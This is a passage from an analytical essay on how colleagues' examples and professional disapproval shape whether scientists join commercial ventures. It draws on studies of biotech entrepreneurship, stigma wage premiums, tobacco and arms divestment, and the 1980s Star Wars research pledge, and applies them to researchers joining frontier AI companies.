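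A random sample of biologists would have included very few entrepreneurs. Stuart and Ding therefore used a case-cohort design, which epidemiologists developed for studying rare diseases. They took all 917 entrepreneurs and added a random sample of 5,120 academic life scientists from the same disciplines and graduation years. They weighted each member of the sample by the number of scientists that person represented, so that the surplus of entrepreneurs would not distort the results. They used publications and patents to track where each person worked, what they worked on and with whom.

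The model estimates each scientist's hazard, which is the rate at which people who have not yet gone into business do so at a given time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares, each x is a characteristic of the scientist or her surroundings that year, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic is related to the hazard. In a simple version of the model, the coefficient on the number of colleagues at the same university who had already gone into business was 0.010. One such colleague therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(0.010), or about 1.01, and ten multiply it by exp(0.10), or about 1.11.

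Stuart and Ding added further factors step by step. The main results from these successive versions were:

| Difference between otherwise similar scientists | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten more entrepreneurs at the same university, before 1990 | 1.20 |
| Ten more entrepreneurs at the same university, from 1990 | 1.07 |
| One more entrepreneur in the same university's science departments | 1.06 |
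| One more entrepreneur in the same medical school | 1.005 |
| Entrepreneurial colleagues more highly cited, by one standard deviation | 1.3 |
| One more co-author elsewhere who was an entrepreneur | 1.6 |

Most of these effects shrank when the model included all the variables at once. Ten entrepreneurial colleagues then raised the hazard by 14 percent before 1990 and by only 3 percent afterwards. A scientist's own position mattered much more. Holding a patent multiplied the hazard by 2.3, and working at one of the top 20 universities multiplied it by 1.7.

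Even the larger effects are percentage increases in a low rate. Suppose a university employs 100 biologists, and one of them goes into business every two years. If each new entrepreneur raises that rate by 6 percent, she brings in 0.03 more people a year, or 0.3 over a decade. This is similar to the 0.2 used earlier to illustrate the social multiplier, but only if her influence accounts for the whole 6 percent and lasts ten years.

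### Approval or introductions

A colleague who has started a company can make the step look respectable. She can also explain how to deal with the university's lawyers, introduce an investor or invest her own money. Only the gain in respectability is a norm effect. Stuart and Ding tried to isolate it by comparing places and periods in which commercial work was more and less controversial. If colleagues mattered because they made commercial work acceptable, their effect should have been largest where people still disapproved of it. As this predicts, the table shows a much larger effect in science departments than in medical schools, and a larger effect before 1990 than after.

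But practical help from colleagues could produce the same pattern. Medical schools already ran trials for drug companies, so their staff had other ways of meeting people in industry. By the 1990s most research universities had an office that helped professors with patents and licences, which made a colleague's advice less valuable.

The results for co-authors suggest that introductions mattered a lot. For each additional company that a scientist's most commercially active co-author had founded or advised, the scientist's hazard was 1.6 times as high. A co-author who has worked with ten companies probably knows many more investors than one who has worked with two, but hardly makes commerce look more proper. Leroy Hood of the California Institute of Technology, for example, had ties to 11 companies and had written papers with 943 people.

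Janet Bercovitz and Maryann Feldman tracked 1,780 faculty members for *Academic Entrepreneurs* (2008) and found signs of something closer to social pressure. When the head of a department took part in technology transfer (passing research to companies through the university), other members were likely to take part too, sometimes only symbolically. They were more likely to take part in earnest if they saw others they identified with doing so. This resembles the charity game, in which students paid more attention to good examples from people they thought were like them. Symbolic participation could also lead to pluralistic ignorance by making a department look keener on commerce than it was.

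The two studies differ on how much early training matters. Stuart and Ding found no detectable effect of studying at a university with many entrepreneurs once they accounted for where a scientist later worked. Bercovitz and Feldman found that training mattered, but that people followed their current department when its customs conflicted with their training. In both studies, a scientist's current workplace seems to have had more influence than their training.

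### The eminent early entrants

Prominent biologists were the first to break the norm against commercial work, although sociologists who studied the professions had often assumed that people on the fringes would break the rules first because they had less standing to lose. At each stage of their careers, the entrepreneurs had published about 1.7 times as many papers as the scientists in the comparison group, and Harvard alone supplied 184 founders and advisers.

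The first academic biologists to challenge the norm against commercial work were among the most admired in their field. Stuart and Ding think this was mainly because early biotechnology companies needed a lot of money, and investors would back only scientists with outstanding reputations. Eminence may also have partly protected these scientists from colleagues' disapproval, although it did not spare Boyer. Over the following decades, the gap in standing between entrepreneurs and other biologists narrowed. Stuart and Ding argue that by the time less prominent scientists had the chance to go into business, their famous colleagues had already made commercial work more acceptable within the profession.

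The larger effect of highly cited colleagues fits this argument, but such colleagues also have better contacts, as Stuart and Ding point out. The gap would also have narrowed without any change in the norm if investors had acquired more money and become less choosy. Stuart and Ding's data record scientists' actions but not their opinions of one another. Etzkowitz's interviews do record opinions, but do not connect a change of mind to any particular colleague's decision. The claim that eminent entrants changed the profession's standards therefore rests largely on the order of events. Stuart and Ding acknowledge the limits of their evidence: "We can identify structural effects, but we cannot always pinpoint precise mechanisms."

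Even if they are right, the famous scientists who went into business did not make commercial work acceptable quickly. Boyer's choice provoked anger at first, and Harvard's faculty rebelled four years after he helped found Genentech. Someone who studied only the first few years might have concluded that eminent scientists hardened opinion against commercial work by taking part in it.

Most of the 917 scientists were also only advisers, who kept their professorships and lent a company their expertise and names. Stuart and Ding combined advisers with founders because the same factors seemed to predict both. But in *Divergent paths to commercial science* (2011), Waverly Ding and Emily Choi studied 6,138 life scientists and found that founders started earlier in their careers than advisers, and that social networks and employers affected the two activities differently. The combined estimates may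 therefore reflect decisions to advise a company more than decisions to start one.

### Influence and resemblance

As in other studies of peer effects, entrepreneurs may cluster because they were already alike. For example, two biologists may both have chosen a department that welcomed commercial work. They may also have shared circumstances, such as studying the same protein when a drug company became interested in it, or working nearby when an investor opened an office.

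Stuart and Ding dealt with part of this problem by measuring how commercial each scientist's research was. They compared the words in the titles of each scientist's papers with those in papers by scientists who had already gone into business. They also repeated the analysis with only scientists who had earned their doctorates before 1976 and never changed employer afterwards. Genentech was founded in 1976, so these scientists could hardly have chosen universities for their links to biotechnology companies.

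Both entrepreneurial colleagues and prestigious ones still had an effect in this smaller group, but the evidence about acceptability became much weaker. Stuart and Ding write that most of the contrasts survived, but in their results neither of the two comparisons between the periods before and after 1990 remained statistically significant. The estimated extra influence of colleagues before 1990 fell to almost exactly zero. With only 292 entrepreneurs left in the analysis, that estimate doesn't support the original pattern but is too imprecise to rule it out.

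Working with a co-author who went into business multiplied a scientist's hazard of doing the same by 3 if the collaboration began before the co-author's move, and by 1.5 if it began afterwards. If ambitious scientists had sought out entrepreneurs to work with, the later collaborations should have had the larger effect, so deliberate networking is a less likely explanation. The result does not rule out that two people who had worked on the same problem both found something they could sell.

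*The Determinants of Faculty Patenting Behavior* (2005), which Pierre Azoulay wrote with Ding and Stuart, makes that possibility look stronger. The study covered 3,862 life scientists, 473 of whom had applied for patents. Scientists who had a co-author with a patent had 73 percent higher odds of applying for their own first patent. The figure fell to 43 percent after adjustment for how much each scientist had been publishing. It fell to 35 percent, and was no longer statistically significant, after further adjustment for how closely each scientist's work resembled research that others had patented. Azoulay and colleagues warn readers not to treat the association as proof of influence.

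They found that scientists tended to apply for patents just after a burst of publications. Each extra paper in the previous year raised the odds of applying by about 10 percent, whereas the total number of earlier papers made no difference. This suggests that many scientists patented because they had just discovered something promising. Co-authors who make a discovery together both have a reason to patent it, even if neither influences the other.

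Bercovitz and Feldman's work offers some evidence against this explanation. SSTI's *Study Suggests Cultural Changes in Universities Could Be Key to Promoting Greater Tech Transfer* reports that their 2004 draft, based on two medical schools, found enthusiasm for technology transfer in pockets unrelated to the departments' specialities. Shared research topics would not produce such pockets, but the draft did not rule out that departments had created them by hiring people who already shared their views.

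### Laws, funding and Genentech

Much else changed at the same time. In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. The Reagan administration cut federal research funding, so universities sought money from industry. Investors' enthusiasm for Genentech showed professors how much their knowledge might be worth. Universities also set up offices to find and license inventions. According to Etzkowitz, a memo from one such office led the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne to report some of his discoveries.

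Stuart and Ding compare scientists within the same year, so a law that affected all of them equally cannot explain why those with entrepreneurial colleagues were more likely to go into business. For the same reason, their model cannot show how much of the national change came from colleagues' examples and how much from laws and money. Colleagues could have influenced each other in every department and still account for only a small part of that change.

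None of the other causes looks sufficient alone. Azoulay and colleagues found that biologists were already patenting before the Bayh-Dole Act and did so more often afterward. Etzkowitz argues that scientists had long had chances to make money from their research, but their norms had kept them from doing so. Perhaps money and legal changes led the first people to ignore those norms, and their example then made it easier for others. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

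The prospect of new medicines may also have made commercial work easier to accept. *Not in the job description* (2018), by Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan, used survey data on 2,094 American academics and found that life scientists who cared more about contributing to society applied for more patents. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on this motive applied for about 60 percent more, while caring about salary made no significant difference. The survey dates from 2001 and 2003, when commercial work was already respectable, so it can't show what changed biologists' minds in the 1970s. But it suggests that many biologists could see a patent as a way of helping patients, which is much easier to defend to colleagues than a wish to be rich.

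### AI researchers leaving universities

AI researchers have moved into companies on a larger scale. Economists followed 42,000 of them between 2001 and 2021 by linking published papers to US Census Bureau employment records. They report in a Russian-language column, bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), that the share working in business rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The University of Chicago's summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, adds that moves out of universities accelerated around 2017 and that young researchers joining large, long-established firms drove the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic were too new to be among those firms, so the study mostly covers an earlier generation of employers.

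Researchers have continued to move to companies since. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, cites Stanford's AI Index on where new AI PhDs go to work. In 2011 about 41 percent went to companies and 42 percent stayed in universities; by 2022 the figures were 71 and 20 percent. The article also mentions a joke that circulated among academics in 2026, "I'm joining Anthropic". The joke works only if people think the move has become common, so it is a small piece of evidence about a descriptive norm.

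More recently, people from many other fields have joined AI companies. *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian account of an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that the magazine identified more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, including physicists, economists and philosophers. The true number is probably higher. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics. In September the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing professors to AI companies (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

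No published study appears to have tested whether AI researchers are more likely to join a company after a colleague or co-author does. Economists have mostly studied pay, computing power and how these moves affect research. The data for such a study exist, because papers identify co-authors and employment records show when people moved. But even with an analysis like Stuart and Ding's, it would be hard to tell whether researchers influenced each other or made the same choice because they were already alike. Recruiters also often hire several members of a research group at once, which could look like influence.

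A better test might build on *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which uses acceptance decisions at a leading AI conference to study computer scientists' careers. Whether a borderline paper gets in is partly luck. If acceptance makes its author more likely to join a top firm, economists could compare her labmates' later career choices with those of researchers in labs whose papers were narrowly rejected, much as Dahl and colleagues did with Norwegian fathers. They would have to make sure the accepted paper hadn't also brought the labmates to recruiters' attention.

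The history of biology suggests that such an effect might be strongest in fields with little experience of industry. Computer scientists, like medical school faculty, were used to working with companies long before the present argument began, so one more departure probably changes little. The first mathematician or philosopher to leave a department for OpenAI may do more to change what colleagues there consider a normal career. The comparison with biology is imperfect, however, because biologists who advised companies kept teaching in their departments, while 爱范儿 reports that about 70 percent of AI researchers who left academia were still at companies five years later.

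The objections differ too. Biologists worried mainly that profit would make science secretive and distort its aims. That concern also applies to AI, since researchers who move to industry publish an estimated 65 percent fewer papers, but people who fear a catastrophe are more troubled by the technology itself. Biologists could answer much of the criticism by continuing to publish after a short delay, but AI researchers have no similar compromise to offer colleagues who think the technology is too dangerous to build at the present pace. A computer science department may therefore be comfortable with jobs in industry and still disagree over capabilities work, and figures that count both as moves to industry can't show whether that disagreement is shrinking.

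## What disapproval costs an industry

Disagreement over capabilities work matters to AI companies only if it affects whom they can hire, what they pay, how much money they can raise or which laws they face. If it affects none of these, a recruit who makes a company look respectable does not benefit it by doing so. Tobacco companies and arms makers have faced disapproval for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the effects.

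### The price of a bad reputation

Adam Smith thought that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public considered their work disreputable. He predicted that if opinion changed, more people would apply and pay would fall. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested this idea with Swiss wage data and two laboratory experiments.

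They first asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral 20 industries were, and compared the ratings with about 32,600 wage reports. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 percent more per hour, after adjustment for factors such as workers' experience and industry size. Since the researchers had picked these industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 that research assistants had chosen without knowing the purpose. The premium was then 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using those of a broadly representative sample. Some of the premium may have nothing to do with morality, because the industries in the first set that the researchers expected people to condemn included two kinds of banking, and banks may pay well for other reasons.

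The first experiment removed that problem by changing only the moral character of the work. Each of 240 participants joined a market of six workers, who named the wage they wanted for writing advice to a stranger. In some markets the advice was honest and made little difference. In others it was a lie that would probably cost the stranger money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. Over 15 rounds, the wage for honest advice settled near 2.90 Swiss francs, while lying paid roughly 1.50 to 3 francs more. The gap grew over time, even though people who held out could see photographs of the others and what they had earned. Workers eventually filled about six jobs a round in the honest markets, but fewer than four in the markets for lying.

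The wage premium depends on the pay that the last person an employer needs to hire will accept, so widespread disapproval does not guarantee a premium. Suppose 100 people can do a job that pays $500,000 a year, and a company wants 40 of them. If 60 have no objection to the work, the other 40 can refuse without raising the company's wages. But suppose only 30 have no objection, and the next ten each want an extra $100,000. If the company pays everyone the same, it must spend another $4 million a year, including $3 million for the 30 who had no objection.

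In the second case, a recruit who reassures others can save the company money. If the ten reluctant candidates will then accept an extra $80,000 instead of $100,000, the company saves $800,000 a year. In the first case it saves nothing, however many people she reassures.

### Who takes the jobs

Before the market opened, Schneider and colleagues had participants play a dice game in which they could lie to gain money at the expense of another player and the charity. About a quarter did. In the markets for dishonest advice, these people asked for work 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for everyone else. The two groups behaved alike when the work was honest.

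The second experiment closely resembled the dilemma of George the chemist. In each market, six people could compete for four jobs. Each job involved choosing a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computers would fill any job that people refused, so refusing could not reduce the number of jobs done. But someone who took a job could give up 0.20 francs to move 0.40 francs instead of 0.60, which the computers never did. Anyone who cared only about the consequences therefore had a good reason to take a job and limit the damage.

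People who had been honest in the dice game still tended to avoid the gun jobs. They held one in 44 percent of rounds, compared with 65 percent for people who had lied. In the last five rounds, the gun jobs paid about 0.95 francs. The reverse job, which involved a true statement and moved money to the gun-safety charity, paid about 0.60. One participant asked to leave, knowing that this would give up substantial earnings and would not change the donations.

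This result is awkward for critics of AI companies. It suggests that people will refuse the work even when they are completely replaceable, and that this can raise an employer's costs. But it also suggests that disapproval leaves the work to those who mind it least, who are then paid extra to do it.

Schneider and colleagues expected those people to behave worse once hired, but workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the damage 34 percent of the time, while workers in the beneficial job paid to increase the benefit only 17 percent of the time. Higher wages may have made workers in the harmful job more willing to pay, since adjusting for wages shrank the difference to ten percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant. They may also have wanted to make up for taking a harmful job.

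That comparison does little to ease concerns about sorting, because it compares one kind of job with another. Across both kinds, people who had been honest in the dice game chose the more generous option 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the others. A harmful job filled by honest people would probably have done less harm. This gives some support to the usual reply that AI companies would be more dangerous without people who worry about safety. How much that matters depends on what a worried employee can change. In the experiment, a participant could cut the damage by a third at a cost of a fifth of a franc, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for an engineer at a frontier company.

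### How workers answer blame

The sociologist Everett Hughes wrote about "dirty work" in the 1950s. *Contextualizing Dirty Work* defines it as work that carries a stigma because people associate it with something physically, socially or morally objectionable, as with the jobs of exterminators and prison officers. Someone building AI models could face only the moral kind of stigma, and her job would still impress most people.

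Research suggests that workers in stigmatized jobs tend to think well of themselves, according to Ashforth and Kreiner's *How can you do it?* (1999). The paper attributes this to the strong culture that stigma encourages within the occupation or workgroup. Members learn to give the work a better meaning, change the standard by which they judge it, or concentrate on its less objectionable parts. They also choose flattering comparisons and give less weight to outsiders' opinions.

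The reasons AI companies' employees give for continuing their work, such as the danger of leaving it to a more reckless rival, could also protect their self-respect. Such reasons can still be true, as when a prison officer says that somebody has to guard the prisoners. If Ashforth and Kreiner's account applies, harsh criticism from outside could bring employees closer together and make them less willing to listen, even while it deters potential recruits.

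Sadri and Moschieri (2022), in *The Perverse Consequence of Firms' Negative Publicity in Stigmatized Industries*, found something similar among 408 chief executives of 205 arms firms between 1998 and 2017. When a firm received bad publicity, its chief executive became more likely to join the board of another arms company, especially if the executive was not already well known. Sadri and Moschieri suggest that other firms took the criticism as a sign of loyalty to the industry. They infer that motive from the appointments, but even without it, the pattern is a reason not to assume that public blame makes a person less welcome among their peers.

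### Refusing to invest

Campaigners who ask universities to sell their shares in oil companies face a version of the replaceability argument, since every seller needs a buyer. In *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) accepted that the direct effects would be small. University endowments and public pension funds held only about 2 to 5 percent of their money in fossil fuel shares, and less scrupulous investors would quickly buy whatever they sold. Of the more than 1,000 organisations that might have divested substantially from tobacco shares, only about 80 had ever done so.

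They thought stigma was a far greater threat to the companies. It could drive away suppliers, customers and potential employees, and above all make restrictive laws more likely. In almost every campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and apartheid South Africa, campaigners got such laws passed.

That record does not show that divestment produced the laws, because public anger could have led to both. Influence also ran the other way in their own history of the tobacco campaign, where several American pension funds began selling tobacco shares in the mid-1990s partly because the Food and Drug Administration had moved towards tighter regulation. Their comparison of two oil companies is also weak evidence for the effect of moral disapproval. ExxonMobil was worth $407 billion in 2013, while the Russian company Rosneft produced slightly more oil but was worth only $88 billion, a difference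 they attributed to stigma. This stigma was Rosneft's reputation for poor corporate governance, and investors who doubt they will ever see a company's profits have a reason to pay less for its shares even if they have no moral objection to it.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates the direct effect of divestment. When socially conscious investors sell a company's shares, the price must fall far enough to attract other buyers, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. The size of the fall depends on how much of the market's wealth those investors control, what share of firms they shun, and how closely the shunned firms' returns track those of other firms. In the United States, socially conscious investors control less than 2 percent of stock market wealth and shun about a quarter of firms. The returns on the two groups of shares move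 closely together, so a very small fall in price is enough to persuade other investors to hold more of the shunned ones.

The result is an increase in the cost of capital of 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $440,000 a year on $10 billion. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports that even a trade group's much higher estimate of the money in ethical funds would raise the cost by only 8 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices barely moved when companies entered or left the index behind the largest social index fund.

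These two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Berk and van Binsbergen's formula leaves out laws, customers and recruits. Their index test is evidence against the idea that any sign of disapproval frightens investors, but leaving an index attracts little attention, and more prominent criticism can have more effect. *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma* (Sadri, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) found that media condemnation of arms makers could lower their stock returns, particularly when the critics had recognised authority over the matter, as politicians do over illegal conduct. *The Value of Names* reports a median loss of more than $100 million over ten days among mining firms that news coverage linked to the assassination of activists. Investors there were reacting to killings, which is very different from reacting to an industry's general reputation.

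Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that concerned investors buy shares and use their votes, much as some people recommend joining AI companies to influence them. Investors are better placed to do this, because shareholders have a legal right to vote and employees usually have nothing similar. However, an employer may never find another researcher with the same skills, whereas it can easily replace one investor's money with another's. The tiny effect of divestment is therefore poor evidence that refusing to work for a company also has little effect.

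### Arms makers and tobacco money

A company's other activities can protect it from disapproval. *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (Vergne, 2012), a study of the global arms industry, found that firms belonging to several categories attracted less disapproval because people paid less attention to the stigmatised one. By analogy, Google DeepMind may be better protected than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it belongs to a company that most people know for its search engine.

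Companies under attack can also leave the business. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that arms firms were more likely to sell arms assets after media attacks on them and, to a lesser extent, on their peers. This is good evidence that disapproval changes what managers do. But the new owner can keep making weapons, and its managers may care less about criticism.

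Universities that refuse tobacco money are a closer parallel to researchers who refuse jobs, because the sponsor wants to be associated with respectable people as well as to have their work. *Universities and tobacco money* describes opponents' argument that accepting the funding helps maintain the industry's legitimacy. The University of Sydney was the first to refuse, in 1982. Few others followed, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Ongoing Relationships Between the Tobacco Industry and Universities*, and the University of California adopted a policy against barring its researchers from taking the money.

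American schools of public health were more willing, but they also had something to gain. When Harvard's school voted to refuse tobacco money in 2002, it became eligible for grants from the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking body created by a legal settlement with the industry. The Harvard Crimson reported that the foundation had set aside $2.5 million for researchers at schools that turned tobacco companies down. *Some Campuses Decide Tobacco Company Money Is Tainted* (Finder, 2008) described the same incentive on other campuses. At Johns Hopkins, which extended its public health school's ban to the whole university, an internal analysis had found that the medical school would hardly notice the loss (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *ORA.3 Organization Policy on Tobacco Company Funding*). A refusal that costs an institution almost nothing is weaker evidence of its convictions.

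Some universities still accepted tobacco money. Philip Morris gave Duke University $37 million between 2004 and 2014, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. In Britain, universities agreed a protocol on tobacco funding with the charity Cancer Research UK, but *Conflicted and confused?* found that many of their policies did not make clear whether they covered donations, scholarships or money that came through an intermediary.

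Intermediaries had long been important to the industry. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes how tobacco companies set up supposedly independent research bodies from the 1950s onwards. Litigation settlements closed three of these bodies in the late 1990s, which universities' refusals had not done. In 2017 Philip Morris International announced a new foundation with about $80 million a year to spend.

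This time the refusal was much broader. The deans of 19 public health schools in the United States and Canada jointly declined the foundation's money (Dyer, 2018, *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation*). *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which calls the foundation a "legitimising veil", reports that nearly all governments and credible campaign groups also avoided it. It credits much of this to an international treaty on tobacco control, which had already told governments to protect their health policies from the industry. Those who refused in 2018 had a clear rule to follow and many others refusing with them, which Sydney did not have in 1982.

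None of this shows that refusing the money reduced smoking, and Ansar and colleagues describe tobacco companies' cash flows as booming. The best evidence that losing legitimacy hurt the industry is how much it would pay to regain some. Philip Morris International committed $80 million a year to a research foundation, which suggests that it valued scientists' opinions, although it also had new nicotine products to promote.

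Frontier AI companies' own researchers publish work that other scientists read and respect, so the companies don't need to borrow credibility in this way. This suggests they have much more legitimacy to lose than tobacco firms do.

### Pay and retention at AI companies

Tobacco companies have also had trouble recruiting. Schneider and colleagues note that two of them considered the problem serious enough to mention in reports to shareholders. Philip Morris once advertised to students with the line "How much would you like and how soon can you start?"

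The closest case in technology is Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019, former recruiters told CNBC that the share of graduates from leading universities who accepted Facebook's full-time offers had fallen from about 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent. Facebook disputed the figures. Its total staff still grew from about 25,000 at the end of 2017 to about 45,000 at the end of 2019, so any drop in acceptances may have affected whom it hired more than how many.

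The very high pay at AI companies is weak evidence that people disapprove of the work. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People who already build frontier models at OpenAI are willing to do such work, so Meta had little need to compensate them for moral qualms. It was bidding for skills and knowledge that very few people have.

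Retention figures have a similar weakness, because they leave out anyone who objected to the industry too strongly to take a job in it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recruits for two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some may have preferred Anthropic's reputation for caution, while others may have wanted shares in a smaller, fast-growing company. If reputation was the reason, disapproval drove some staff away from OpenAI without making the industry any smaller.

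To separate the effects of disapproval and scarcity on a researcher's pay, economists would need to know what she could earn for equally difficult work that nobody objects to. Scarcity should also raise her pay at a hospital or a trading firm, whereas disapproval should raise it only at a frontier AI company. A survey could offer researchers pairs of imaginary jobs that differed in salary and in whether they involved capabilities work. Schneider and colleagues cite research suggesting that such stated preferences predict where people end up working. The answers of researchers who would accept capabilities work for a little more money would matter more than the averages, because their reluctance determines how much extra companies have to pay.

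Scarcity may also be why disapproval affects employers. When only a few dozen people can do a job, an employer may need some who have doubts about it. The employer must then pay them more, change what they dislike, or do without them.

For this reason, labour gives the best support to the view that refusing to participate has an effect. It is also the only channel here with randomised evidence that disapproval raises an employer's costs. Even so, the increase implied by the Swiss estimates is fairly modest. If wages made up a third of a company's spending, a 10 percent premium would raise its total costs by about 3 percent, which a company that can offer one person $100 million could easily afford. Restrictive laws could cost an AI company far more, but the evidence that disapproval leads to such laws is much weaker.

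## When professions refused to take part

Some professions have refused to do certain work to try to turn disapproval of it into laws or budget cuts. Their members argued openly that taking part would make the work look respectable, so their campaigns resemble the dispute over joining AI companies more closely than the history of tobacco or arms does.

### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a US defence against nuclear missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, grew into a large research programme on lasers, particle beams and interceptors. In 1985 its officials began recruiting at universities. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, complained that one official, James Ionson, had claimed that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and lead Congress to fund the programme more generously (*Star Wars and the debate among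 physicists*, Physics Today, 1985). Gray said that nobody should take SDI research at MIT as an endorsement by the university.

Usually only an industry's critics say it wants respectable people associated with it. Here a man in charge of recruiting apparently said so himself. His statement is good evidence of what the programme's officials hoped for, but it doesn't show that any member of Congress thought better of SDI because a professor had taken its money.

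The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in each application for funding, Physics Today reported in the same issue. Carlsmith's case suggests a less pessimistic view of disclaimers, but Mermin had a different audience in mind. Officials were counting applications, and a senator who heard the total would not learn of the applicants' misgivings. By August 1985 academics had sent in close to 2,000. When a reporter asked about the opposition, Dwight Duston, whose office paid for the university research, cited the academics' "overwhelming response" (The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*).

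David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, started a petition against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which organisers later merged with one from the University of Illinois. The petition, as posted on the American Physical Society's website, warns that individual researchers who took part would "give legitimacy to this program" just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. Signers promised neither to solicit nor to accept SDI money. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers said 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed (Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests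 Not Likely to Cripple Program*).

Staff at government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI's budget, but they did not promise to refuse SDI money. They had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them such a pledge would have meant promising to resign. More than 1,600 had signed the letter by June. These staff, who worked closest to the weapons, protested but stayed in their jobs, as have most of the AI employees who have signed letters.

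The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. Ionson said it would have no effect, because most signers worked in fields the programme didn't need. His office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund a tenth of them. He had reason to play down the boycott, but Gronlund also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. SDI could replace almost anyone who refused, so if the pledge had any effect on the programme, it had to be by changing other people's opinions, above all in Congress.

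Congress gave SDI much less than the president asked for. These figures come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. Each fiscal year began in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
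| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |

Congress cut the 1985 budget request for SDI by more than a fifth before anybody had drafted the pledge. It cut the 1987 request by a third, after the organisers had announced their totals. If it had cut that request by 24 percent, as it had the year before, SDI would have received about $3.6 billion instead of $3.2 billion. The pledge might have helped to produce that $400 million difference. But the administration may also have asked for more than it expected to get, which would make the cuts look larger than they were.

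SDI kept growing nonetheless. Hale (1987), of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House committee that SDI's share of the Pentagon's research budget had risen from 4 percent in 1984 to 9 percent in 1987. Its funding in dollars did not shrink until 1991, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

Some senators did make use of the scientists. Two of them, Daniel Evans and J. Bennett Johnston, sponsored the news conference where the laboratory staff presented their letter. They had also assembled 48 senators who wanted a lower budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun* describes this coalition but lists other reasons for its strength: budget deficits and a new law to reduce them, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that January, and a Soviet arms control offer. Scribner's 1987 article, *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, gives more weight to discouraging technical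 studies and to anger in Congress at the administration's new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

On 5 August 1986 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to set aside an amendment that would have cut SDI to $3.24 billion (Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557*). A milder amendment, for $3.56 billion, then failed by 49 to 50 (Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 558*). Swaying one senator could have changed either result. The critics still got roughly the cut they wanted, because the House had voted for even less funding. The physicist John Kogut, who helped to organise the pledge, wrote that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*). He may have been right, but senators who already wanted to save money would also have had reason to quote Nobel laureates.

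The pledge was a poor guide to what physicists thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, knew that people could dismiss petitions as unrepresentative, so it paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. A senator might have concluded from the pledge alone that physicists wanted the research stopped, or from the 3,000 proposals alone that they wanted the weapons.

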